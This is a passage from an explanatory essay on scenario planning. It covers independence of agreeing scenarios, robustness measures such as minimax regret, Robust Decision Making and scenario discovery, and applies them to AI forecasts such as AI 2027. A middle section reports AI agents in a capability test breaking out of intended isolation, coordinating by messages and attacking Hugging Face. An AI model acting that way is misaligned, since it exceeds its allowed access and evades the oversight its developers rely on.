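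She then tries a weaker condition, under which the scientist already knows that the core assumption produces the result. That sounds more plausible, but models usually share many false assumptions besides the core. Even when they don't, two models may use rival equations for the same process, and at most one of those equations is adequate. The success of one model then counts against the other, so the results are still not independent.

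*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to Harris, accepts much of this criticism but defends a smaller benefit. If a modeller swaps one false assumption for another and the result still follows, she has learned that the result didn't depend on the one she removed. Her confidence should rise a little, and more if she had seriously suspected that assumption. She doesn't need independent models for this, since each swap removes one possible source of error. High confidence is much harder to justify. Every assumption in the models would have to be true or shown not to matter, because a single false assumption that all the models share could be producing the result.

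Shell's finding about Iran's oil reserves is an example of the smaller benefit. Because the finding held at every level of demand, the planners could stop worrying about the demand figures. But if all four scenarios used the same estimate of the reserves, their agreement gave the planners no reason to trust that estimate.

Harris's point about bathroom scales applies even more strongly to scenarios, because people make them up. A climate model can at least produce results that its builders didn't choose, whereas a scenario writer can add or remove a chemical spill in one sentence. The scenario is connected to the world only through what the writer knows. If she has seen the chemical store's inspection records, her decision to include a spill carries some information about the store, but it carries none if she included the spill only because the set of scenarios needed a disaster.

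Agreement between scenarios is therefore closer to agreement between witnesses. Its strength as evidence depends on how many of them saw something themselves and how many only heard about it from the others.

### What five scenarios are worth

Suppose the water manager thinks the chemical store has a 30% chance of leaking in the next twenty years. Five people write scenarios for her, and all five include a leak. Suppose also that each writer, because of what they know, is twice as likely to include a leak if one will happen as if one won't.

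The calculation is easiest in odds. A 30% chance means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Each independent scenario that includes the leak doubles the odds, so five of them multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, to about 13.7. That is a probability of 13.7/14.7, or about 93%. But if all five writers took the leak from the same newspaper article, they count as one source, so the odds double only once, to about 0.86, and the probability rises to only 46%.

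Most sets of scenarios fall somewhere between these extremes. A rough way to place them is to calculate an effective number of sources,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of scenarios and *r* is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent sources to 1 for copies. Five scenarios with *r* = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Five scenarios that all include the leak | Effective number of sources | Probability of a leak |
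|---|---|---|
| Independent (*r* = 0) | 5 | 93% |
| Slightly related (*r* = 0.2) | 2.8 | 75% |
| Closely related (*r* = 0.6) | 1.5 | 54% |
| Copies (*r* = 1) | 1 | 46% |

The formula is only a heuristic here. It is exact for a different problem, calculating the precision gained by averaging equally correlated measurements. Nobody can measure *r* for a set of scenarios, and some pairs will be more closely related than others. The formula still shows how quickly adding similar scenarios stops helping. With *r* = 0.6, the effective number never exceeds 1.7, so even a thousand scenarios that all included the leak would not raise its probability above 58%.

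The assumption that each scenario doubles the odds matters at least as much as *r*. Scenario writers often aim for a wide range of futures rather than the most likely ones, and they like events that make a good story. If they would be just as likely to include a leak when none was coming as when one was, each scenario leaves the odds unchanged, and the probability stays at 30% however many agree.

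Scenarios that omit the leak are also evidence, and their weight depends on how often writers include leaks in general. Suppose a writer includes the leak 80% of the time if it is coming and 40% of the time if it isn't. Each omission then cuts the odds of a leak to a third of what they were, because the chances of omitting it are 20% and 60%. If three of five independent scenarios include the leak, its probability falls slightly, to about 28%. But if the chances of including it are 20% and 10%, an omission is only weak evidence, and the same three out of five raise the probability to 73%. Each inclusion doubles the odds in both cases, so the difference comes from the omissions, and a planner who only counts how many scenarios include the leak will miss it.

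Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, uses the same kind of arithmetic to argue that critics have asked for too much independence. The combined effect of several pieces of evidence is the product of their separate effects, multiplied by a correction for how well each hypothesis explains their agreement. In one of his examples, ten climate models each favour a hypothesis by a factor of only 1.5, and a shared error explains their agreement five times better than the truth of the hypothesis does. The combined factor is 1.5¹⁰/5, or about 12, which should raise someone's confidence from 50% to more than 90%. Dethier describes these assumptions as pessimistic, if anything.

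These numbers are less pessimistic than they look. If the ten models were copies of one another, the correction would be a factor of 1.5⁹, or about 38, rather than five. About six fully independent models would give a total of 12, so Dethier is assuming that more than half of the models' apparent independence is real. He has some grounds for this with climate models, since scientists test them against observations, and models that get something wrong also tend to disagree with one another. Scenarios rarely go through tests like these. But his general point still holds. Planners can learn from agreement without proving strict independence, but they have to judge how much of the agreement a shared mistake could explain.

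Dethier also shows that agreement cannot settle some questions. Suppose every model puts the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Then every model also puts it between 1 and 5°C, so agreement alone gives no reason to prefer the narrower range. Agreement can help with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the warming lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Similarly, agreement between scenarios might help the water manager decide whether the town will need outside water. But all the scenarios that require two weeks of it also require one week, so she can't use their agreement to decide how much to buy and has to look at how the amounts vary.

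### Testing for independence

Since nobody can measure *r*, planners have to look for signs of it. Authorship is the easiest place to start. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story about AI systems that take over AI research, and it has two endings. In the first, developers race ahead and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the second, they slow down and survive. Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen each worked on nearly all of the story, and that Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In both endings, the United States and China make a deal, and China's AI has goals that its developers didn't intend. Because the same team wrote both endings, a reader shouldn't count these similarities as agreement between two independent scenarios.

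Lifland's account also shows that authors choose what to include deliberately, based partly on their views about storytelling. His team tried to be as plausible as possible for the level of detail, but they didn't simply write down the most likely event at each point. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any given month leaves it out, even though it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. The team tried to correct for this, and Lifland thinks they should probably have included more strange events.

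Authors in different organisations may still rely on the same source, so the manager should next trace where each finding came from. If the council's scenario and an insurer's scenario both include the leak, she should ask both organisations for their evidence. She may find that the council cited a consultant, and that the consultant and the insurer used the same inspection from 2019. The two scenarios would then count as roughly one piece of evidence for the leak.

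Causal assumptions are harder to compare. It is better to write out the chain of causes in each scenario than to treat models as related because their results are close. Pirtle and colleagues explain that two models can reach the same result through quite different mechanisms, and that all accurate models will look related simply because they are accurate. In the water company's table, Dry decades is about rainfall and Boom town is about population, but in both of them the works fall short in a hot August. If the staff have overestimated how much water people use in hot weather, they may be wrong in both scenarios.

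The most informative test is still to remove a shared premise, as CFG did with its arms race and Levins with his growth equation. Suppose all four of the water company's scenarios assume that the town stores one day's supply of treated water. If the manager raises that to five days, a four-day spill no longer requires outside water, though a long drought still does. The finding that the town needs outside water now holds in fewer scenarios, and she can investigate adding storage, which is cheaper than a pipeline. If the finding had still held in all four, she could have stopped worrying about the amount of storage, but not about the other premises the scenarios share.

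### Where two rival camps agreed

Two groups with opposite views about AI provide an unusual test case. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, from the *AI 2027* team, expect AI to transform the world radically within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect it to be more like electricity or the internet, which took decades to spread. In November 2025 the five of them and Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together, published an essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

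Several of their shared expectations depend on *strong AGI*, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do almost everything humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

| What both groups expected | Condition or date |
|---|---|
| AI will mostly be a tool, unable to work autonomously for long periods, and will spread gradually | Until strong AGI exists |
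| Automating parts of AI research will speed up progress, but not dramatically | Until strong AGI exists |
| AI may match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3 | Possible by 2027 or 2028 |
| Strong AGI will probably not have arrived, and AI will be unable to discover new science independently | Early 2029 |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | End of 2029 |
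| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | No date |

They also made joint recommendations:

- Fund research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems behave as people intend, but also build controls that work if alignment fails.
- Keep current AI systems from running critical systems on their own, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Require developers to disclose their safety measures, allow independent audits and protect whistleblowers.
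- Build technical expertise inside government.
- Help useful AI products to spread through the economy.
- Watch for rapid improvement in AI capabilities that a company keeps secret.

Each group had publicly committed itself to a view that the other rejects, which makes their agreement much better evidence than agreement inside one think tank. But the evidence is weakened by the fact that both groups were looking at the same AI systems and test results, and didn't write down their predictions separately. Carlini drafted the essay after talking to the others, and they edited it until everyone was satisfied, which favours wording that nobody minds. Saying something is "possible by 2027 or 2028", for example, would not be wrong if it never happened.

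By early October 2026 few of the dates had arrived, but some of the expectations could already be checked.

Progress on benchmarks has been faster than most people would have guessed from such cautious wording. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up the foundation uses to compare models. It scored 99.9% in another set-up with memory features that OpenAI had designed. OpenAI says this saturates the test, which is debatable because the joint expectation was about a single system that nobody had to tune for each task.

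SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct answers, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Both findings are good reasons not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of ability at the job, a mistake Narayanan and Kapoor had warned about in the joint essay.

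The scenarios' shared expectation about long autonomous work already looks doubtful. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tests are unreliable beyond 16 hours. That is two working days, but a system that fails half the time is hardly reliable enough to work unsupervised.

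The laboratories' own claims go further, and outsiders haven't verified them. Anthropic wrote in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its systems can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

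The clearest sign of autonomy was an unwanted incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Such agents are hard to describe as tools waiting for instructions, although the phrase "long periods" was vague enough to leave room for argument.

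The scenarios' shared claim that AI will be unable to discover new science in early 2029 could be shown wrong before then, since a system that can do it in 2026 will presumably still be able to in 2029. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs that a computer can check, which makes them easier to trust than an ordinary company announcement. But OpenAI says the others could contain errors, and a checked proof doesn't show who chose the problem or whether the result is new. If a fair number of the manuscripts hold up, and if mathematics counts as science, the claim will have failed more than two years early.

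Outside mathematics the evidence is weaker. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

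So two groups that disagree about nearly everything in the long run seem to have made at least one of the same mistakes about the near future, and perhaps two. In both cases they expected too little of AI. The most likely explanation is that they were all judging from the systems of 2025. A shared source like this can be hard to notice when the scenarios have different authors.

### Whether the recommendations survive

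A failed prediction doesn't necessarily invalidate the advice published with it. We can check by removing the premise, as before. The advice needs a new argument only if it depended on AI being unable to work alone for long.

The advice to keep AI away from critical systems easily holds up. Asterisk gives this advice because AI systems will often be misaligned in ways that tests miss. That is even more worrying if the systems are more autonomous. The case for openness about AI development also holds up, because the two groups defended it as useful whether or not AI ever starts to improve itself rapidly. Government expertise is probably more useful when capabilities change faster than expected.

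The advice to help AI spread through the economy is less secure, because both groups expected industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they became convinced that AI was reliable. If firms can hand over days of work at a time to systems that sometimes break the limits set for them, the benefits may be larger, but so are the risks of adopting AI before anyone has checked its reliability. The groups said they weren't recommending AI everywhere as fast as possible, so the advice should be given tighter conditions rather than withdrawn.

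Auditing survives too, but it carries a risk that the joint essay doesn't mention. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation. Testing dangerous abilities means letting a system use them, so more testing without better containment could cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

The two groups never agreed about alignment as much as they seemed to. Narayanan and Kapoor think ways of controlling AI other than alignment will help manage its effects. The *AI 2027* group accepts this for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. Both groups can support the same budget for now, but if AI keeps improving faster than both expected, they will probably want to spend it differently.

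Most of this advice has also had a fairly easy test so far. It consists largely of precautions against capable AI, and the predictions failed because AI became more capable than expected. If progress had stalled instead, the auditors and government experts would have cost about as much and had less work to do.

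## Comparing actions across scenarios

Auditors and government experts may be worth having in most scenarios and still be a poor use of money if something else would do more good. To find out, planners have to compare rival actions in each scenario, then weigh the results when different scenarios favour different actions. They can weigh the results in several sensible ways, which can lead to different choices from the same figures.

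### Four measures of robustness

Suppose the water manager's engineers estimate what three actions would be worth over twenty years in three of her scenarios, in millions of pounds after costs:

| Action | Boom town | Spill | Dry decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: storage in the town and leak repair | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| B: desalination plant | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| C: pipeline to the next valley | 9 | 4 | 0 |

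The pipeline is the best action in a boom but worthless in a long drought. The desalination plant is expensive to run, so its benefits greatly exceed its costs only in a drought. Storage does fairly well in every scenario but is the best action only after a spill.

Write *u*(*a*, *s*) for the benefit of action *a* in scenario *s*, best(*s*) for the highest benefit that any action achieves in that scenario, and *n* for the number of scenarios. Planners commonly use four measures:

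| Measure | Formula for action *a* | Choose the action with |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (*maximin*) | the minimum over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*) | the highest value |
| Largest regret (*minimax regret*) | the maximum over *s* of best(*s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*) | the lowest value |
| Equal-weight average | the sum over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*), divided by *n* | the highest value |
| Share above a threshold *t* | the number of scenarios in which *u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *t*, divided by *n* | the highest value |

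The best results in the three scenarios are 9, 5 and 12, which gives:

| Action | Worst case | Regret in each scenario | Largest regret | Average | Share of at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: storage | **5** | 3, 0, 7 | **7** | 5.33 | **3 of 3** |
| B: desalination | 1 | 8, 1, 0 | 8 | **5.67** | 1 of 3 |
| C: pipeline | 0 | 0, 1, 12 | 12 | 4.33 | 1 of 3 |

The manager builds storage if she goes by the worst case or by regret, and the desalination plant if she goes by the average. Storage does best in the last column only because the threshold is 5. At 7, storage fails in every scenario, while each of the other options passes in one. The threshold therefore needs its own justification, such as a legal duty to keep the taps running.

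The worst case depends on a single cell for each action, so the desalination plant would still lose if it were worth £1.2 billion in a drought. The average uses every cell, but it depends on how the staff divided the future into scenarios. Suppose they split Boom town into two scenarios, one about the factory and one about the new residents, with the same benefits in both. The averages become 5.5 for storage and the pipeline and 4.5 for desalination, so desalination drops from first place to last. Splitting a scenario this way doesn't change the worst case or the largest regret.

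Minimax regret has an advantage over the worst-case rule when one scenario is a disaster whatever anyone does. Suppose the manager adds Storms, in which storage loses £30.1 million, desalination £30 million and the pipeline £30.2 million. The worst-case rule would have her build the desalination plant to save £100,000 in Storms, and ignore differences of several million pounds in the other scenarios. The largest regret in Storms is only £0.2 million, so it doesn't affect a choice based on regret. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a main reason why planners like minimax regret, which some of them call "least worst regret". They also tried both rules on random problems, each with three actions and two equally likely scenarios, and with costs drawn between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329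 under minimax regret. Both were much better than choosing at random, which would have averaged 0.5, and the difference between them was small.

### How an unchosen option changes the choice

Minimax regret has a stranger weakness. Suppose we add a fourth action, D, which is to pay the farmers upstream not to irrigate during a drought. D is worth nothing in Boom town or Spill, but £15 million in Dry decades.

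| Action | Regret before D | Regret after D | Largest regret after D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: storage | 3, 0, 7 | 3, 0, 10 | 10 |
| B: desalination | 8, 1, 0 | 8, 1, 3 | **8** |
| C: pipeline | 0, 1, 12 | 0, 1, 15 | 15 |
| D: paying the farmers | – | 9, 5, 0 | 9 |

The manager now builds the desalination plant instead of storage. The suggestion to pay the farmers changed her choice, even though she doesn't pay them and the estimates for storage and desalination haven't changed. Storage still has the better worst case, and desalination still has the better average.

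Her original choice of storage depended just as much on which other actions were on the list. If storage and desalination had been the only actions, their largest regrets would have been 7 and 5, and she would have chosen desalination. Adding the pipeline raised desalination's regret in a boom from 5 to 8, so she chose storage. Adding D reversed the choice again.

Decision theorists say that minimax regret violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding an option should not change a choice unless the new option is the one chosen. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) has an example in which Ida, who minimises regret, is indifferent between three of her four actions. When one of those three becomes unavailable, she prefers one of the remaining two to the other, so no fixed ranking of the actions can describe her choices. Someone who maximises her worst expected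 payoff doesn't have this problem.

This is a practical problem for public spending because bidders can influence the list of options. Anderson and Zachary warn that companies could manipulate the choice between infrastructure projects. In the manager's case, a company that sells desalination plants would gain by proposing the scheme for the farmers. A bidder can use this trick to favour any action that is the best in some scenario, by adding a decoy that does far better in that scenario and terribly in the others. Every action except the decoy then has its largest regret in that scenario, and the bidder's favourite has the smallest of these regrets.

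Sensitivity to the list of actions isn't always irrational. If the farmers really would sell their water, building storage and then suffering a drought is a bigger mistake than the manager had realised. The problem is decoys that nobody could deliver. Anderson and Zachary point to a weaker principle that minimax regret does satisfy. If, in each scenario, some existing action is at least as good as a new one, adding the new action can't change the choice unless it is itself chosen. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls the same idea "independence of never strictly optimal alternatives". A decoy can therefore change the manager's choice only if it beats every existing action in some scenario, so she should ask for proof of the £15 million and needn't worry much about D's other figures.

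She can also protect herself by making a limited judgment about probabilities. Anderson and Zachary describe a compromise in which planners state only as much as they are willing to, such as that one scenario is no more likely than another. They then find each action's largest *expected* regret under any probabilities consistent with those statements. Suppose the manager accepts that Dry decades is no more likely than Boom town. With all four actions on the list, the largest expected regrets are 6.5 for storage, 7.5 for the pipeline, 8 for desalination and 9 for paying the farmers. Storage is again the best choice, because she no longer has to plan as if a drought were certain.

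### Two weak actions that make a robust pair

So far the manager has had to choose one action. If she can divide her money, and half the money buys half the benefit, then half a desalination plant and half a pipeline are worth 5 in Boom town, 4 in Spill and 6 in Dry decades. Measured against the best results in the original table, the pair's largest regret is 6, compared with 7 for storage. The pair's largest regret is also lower than that of the desalination plant alone (8) or the pipeline alone (12), because each does well in the scenario where the other does badly.

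Planners who test actions one at a time would miss this pair. If the manager required every action to be worth at least 4 in every scenario, she would reject both the plant and the pipeline, even though the two together meet that requirement. A list of individually robust policies, like the one CFG drew up for Europe, leaves out such pairs. Lempert (2017), in *Scenarios Emergent!*, uses a similar case to explain robust strategies. A chart compares three strategies by how far their costs exceed the cheapest option as input prices change, and the suggested robust strategy combines two of them.

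Storage alone still has a better worst case than the pair, 5 against 4, and a better average. Desalination also works better combined with storage than with the pipeline. A mixture of two-thirds storage and one-third desalination has a largest regret of about 4.7, the lowest of any mixture of the three.

This comparison also depends heavily on the assumption that half the money buys half the benefit. A pipeline with half the capacity still needs a trench all the way to the next valley. If the half-sized plant and half-sized pipeline each delivered only 40% of the full benefit, the pair's largest regret would be 7.2, slightly worse than that of storage. But some combinations are worth more than the sum of their parts. For example, a small desalination plant could run all winter if the town had somewhere to store the water. Planners therefore need to estimate the benefits of a promising combination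 directly, which takes more work than adding up rows.

Minimax rules have another limit when the money can be divided. Anderson and Zachary show that when planners use such a rule to choose *n* continuous quantities, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer. If the manager is only deciding how to split her budget between the plant and the pipeline, she is choosing one quantity, so at most two scenarios matter. Here those are Boom town and Dry decades, and she could delete Spill without changing the result. Even if she wrote a thousand scenarios, the answer would depend on at most two, usually extreme ones. Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax rules often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a very few scenarios.

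### How often the measures disagree

The manager's table was built to make the measures disagree. To see how much they disagree in more realistic cases, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, applied ten measures to three planning problems:

- Southern Adelaide, in Australia, needed new water supplies. The researchers compared 72 plans in 125 scenarios.
- The operators of Lake Como, in Italy, had to balance flood protection against irrigation. The researchers compared 19 operating policies in 28 scenarios.
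- The Waas is a hypothetical river modelled on part of the Rhine delta. The researchers compared 11 flood plans in 3,000 scenarios.

For each pair of plans, they checked whether two measures ranked them in the same order. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the measures agreed:

| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
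|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst case and largest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

Outside Adelaide, the three main measures nearly always agreed. In Adelaide's worst scenario, many of the plans had a reliability of 0%, meaning that supply fell short of demand every year. The worst-case measure therefore ranked these plans as equal, although they still differed on the other measures. The low figures for Adelaide reflect many such ties, and don't mean that the worst case usually favoured the opposite plan.

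McPhail and colleagues found that measures agree more when they are calculated in similar ways and when the plans being compared keep the same order in most scenarios. If one plan beats another in every scenario, none of the four measures in the manager's table can rank the second plan higher. Measures of how spread out the results are, rather than how good they are, rank plans very differently. In Adelaide, one such measure, based on how sharply the results cluster, agreed with most other measures on only about 10% of pairs of plans.

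Even the high percentages are less reassuring than they look, because planners mostly care about which plan ranks first. Adelaide's 72 plans form 2,556 pairs, so 95% agreement leaves about 128 pairs in dispute, and the top two plans could be one of those pairs. An earlier search for good plans had also selected these 72. Earlier studies that McPhail and colleagues review had mixed results. Lempert and Collins found in 2007 that three approaches gave similar results, whereas Herman and colleagues found in 2015 that the choice of measure could significantly affect which plan ranked highest.

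It is sensible to calculate several measures, since the manager doesn't need to choose between them if they agree. When they disagree, she should look more closely and choose a measure based on the outcome she most wants to avoid. McPhail and colleagues recommend a threshold measure when there is a hard limit, such as a city not running out of water, and a regret measure when planners worry about building expensive infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary. The same payoff table can also show how much it would be worth to learn which scenario is coming, which helps in deciding how much to spend on research.

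### Robust Decision Making

All these measures take the list of actions as given, but in Robust Decision Making (RDM), planners use the scenarios to improve it. They start with a plan, look for the futures in which it fails, and revise the plan. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006) set out the method and applied it to pollution control over the twenty-first century. A smaller example, from a water agency in Southern California, is easier to follow.

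The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale to a region that was changing from farmland to suburbs. Its 2005 plan was to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, but the plan didn't account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND researchers helped the agency test the plan in 2007.

The participants first **frame the decision** by agreeing on their goals, the available actions, the uncertainties and a model that connects them. The agency wanted to limit the combined cost of the plan and any shortages up to 2030. It considered the plan a failure if that total was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The six main uncertainties included the climate, imported water and whether the agency could carry out its own plan.

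RAND's computer model simulated 200 futures, each with different assumptions, and calculated the plan's costs in each. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them. Nobody knew how likely each future was, so this doesn't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

A statistical search found that the plan's costs were high only when three things happened together: rain and snowfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. Lempert and colleagues say the plan should do reasonably well otherwise. But if every failure needed all three conditions, they must have occurred together in at least 120 of the 200 cases. Either most of the cases were unusually dry, or some of the failures had other causes. The published summary doesn't give the figures needed to tell which.

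The researchers then tried six revised plans. The simplest kept the same early investments but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap passed a preset threshold. This cut failures from nearly 120 to about 30. Adding every proposed improvement at once, with no later updates, eliminated almost all the failures.

The more thorough plans were harder to carry out. The researchers had no better cost data than a ranking of the plans by difficulty, so the comparison was rather rough. The agency chose the plan that combined regular updates with early investment in recycling and in storing water from wet years. That plan failed in 25 cases.

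Most of the improvement therefore came from the promise to keep checking and responding. In the simulation, the agency always acts when the gap gets too large, but a real agency might not if its customers refuse to pay or its board wants to wait another year.

The trade-off step can also show people exactly what they disagree about. If a boom and a spill are equally likely in the manager's original table, desalination has a higher expected benefit than storage when the chance of Dry decades is above 30%, and a lower one when it is below. To choose between the two, her board only needs to agree on whether that chance is above or below 30%.

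Lempert and colleagues report a case in which this kind of question affected a national debate. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress considered renewing the programme in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that, without the programme, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack, which many people found unrealistic. RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain parameters and found that two mattered most: the probability of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses, and the amount Congress would pay the uninsured. Contrary to both estimates, the programme saved taxpayers money if Congress paid almost any compensation.

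### Scenario discovery

The statistical search in the third step is called *scenario discovery*. Bryant explains in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* that planners can use it to design hedges against the failures it finds.

Suppose the water manager simulates her storage plan in 1,000 futures, and it fails in 200. A common algorithm, the patient rule induction method (PRIM), starts with a box that contains all 1,000 runs. It tries trimming a thin slice from each side of the box, such as the runs with the wettest summers or the lowest demand. According to the documentation for TMIP-EMAT, a software package for testing transport plans, the algorithm compares how much each trim would improve the box, makes the best one and repeats the process on the remaining runs. Failures make up a growing share of the runs left in the box.

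Say the algorithm arrives at a region in which summer rainfall is at least 15% lower than today and demand is at least 10% higher. It contains 180 runs, and the plan fails in 150 of them. Analysts give the region two scores:

- *Coverage* is the share of all failures that the region contains: 150/200 = 75%.
- *Density* is the share of runs in the region that are failures: 150/180 = 83%.

Outside the region, the plan fails in only 50 of 820 runs, or about 6%. The manager therefore has a fairly good description of what her plan can't cope with. But the two scores usually pull against each other, as other possible regions show:

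| Region | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain down at least 10% | 360 | 190 | 95% | 53% |
| Rain down at least 15%, demand up at least 10% | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| The same, and leak repairs three years late | 90 | 86 | 43% | 96% |

Lempert's slides add a third consideration, how easy the region is to interpret. A region with seven conditions might score well, but a committee would struggle to remember it or plan for it. The right balance depends on what the region is for. If the manager is designing a hedge, she will probably want high coverage, because the hedge won't be designed for failures the region leaves out. If she is choosing a trigger for an expensive response, density matters more, because low density means false alarms.

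While planners in the earlier sections looked for what scenarios have in common, scenario discovery looks for what *failures* have in common and successes mostly lack. The comparison with successes is a real improvement. In all 1,000 of the manager's runs, for example, the town draws nearly all its water from one river. That fact appears in every failure, so its coverage is 100%, but its density is only 20%, the same as for the whole set. It therefore can't explain why some runs fail and others don't, even though it would look like a perfect recurring finding in a table of ticks.

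The search still can't show whether having a single river matters, because every run has one. The manager would have to simulate a town with two rivers to find out. Density also depends on how she chose the runs. If she had included twice as many dry futures, the scores would have changed even though the town was the same. PRIM also looks for boxes, which can only approximate the diagonal boundaries that many failures have. A town runs short when demand exceeds supply, so a small fall in rain can cause failure if demand rises a lot, and a larger fall can cause it if demand rises only a little. The manager should at least repeat the search on a fresh set of runs to see whether it finds roughly the same region.

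The first plan can also limit the results. Analysts often use a computer to search for candidate plans, and an established version of RDM does this search under a single reference scenario, which can easily miss a robust plan. In the manager's table, a search under Boom town would find the pipeline and a search under Dry decades would find the desalination plant, but neither would find storage. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, tested a remedy on a standard imaginary problem in which a city decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year. They chose a few scenarios with poor outcomes that differed as much as possible from one another, and searched for plans under each. They found more robust plans than the reference scenario had produced, and a wider variety of trade-offs between goals.

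### Could the same modelling work for AI?

Researchers have written many scenarios about AI, but they have rarely tested policies across thousands of simulated futures. A 2026 proposal is to build an open model of AI governance that can generate tens of thousands of futures, so that think tanks can find where their policies fail and prepare responses. One such future is a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes advanced chips. The consequences would depend on whether the factories survived, what the United States had stockpiled, and how other governments reacted.

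Software for the analysis is already available, and the EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* demonstrates it with data from an early published example. RDM also needs a model that believably connects actions to results, though the model doesn't have to predict the future. A water model can rely on the fact that water leaving a reservoir is no longer in it, but there is no comparable rule for how many accidents an AI audit prevents. The proposal therefore seems too optimistic in giving the project its highest rating for tractability on the grounds that it only applies a proven method to a new field.

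A usable model would first need a particular decision, someone who has to make it, and a measurable result. The question "Does AI go well?" is too vague for anyone to count failures. The model would also need rival versions of the important causal links, since changing the numbers in one set of equations can't show that the equations are wrong. It would have to include how companies and governments respond to a policy, because an export ban that works in the first year may encourage its target to build its own factories by the tenth.

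The builders should also check that the model can reproduce some of the past. When RAND researchers compared carbon taxes with technology subsidies, they kept only the versions of their model that matched about fifty years of economic growth and energy use. Those versions still differed by up to a factor of ten in their projected emissions for the middle of this century. Matching the past rules out some bad models but can leave much uncertainty about the future, and for advanced AI the relevant past is only a few years long.

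The proposal itself also warns that if several think tanks adapt the same model, they may all make the same mistakes, whereas today their separate judgments at least err in different ways.

The Taiwan example is probably the best place to start, as long as the question is narrow. A government could ask how many chips to stockpile, and how much to spend on domestic factories, to keep essential services running through a blockade of up to two years. Analysts can count chips, factories and shipping routes, and can test a model against past shortages. A minister could use the model to learn which combination of a long blockade and rising demand would exhaust the stockpile, but would learn little from it about whether advanced AI will be safe.

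## Turning a recurring contingency into preparation

Before spending money to prepare for something that recurs across scenarios, a planner needs to estimate how much of the loss preparation would avoid, what it would cost, how long it would take, and how much warning there would be. For example, a minister who knows what would exhaust a stockpile of chips still needs these estimates to decide whether to build one now or wait until a blockade looks likely.

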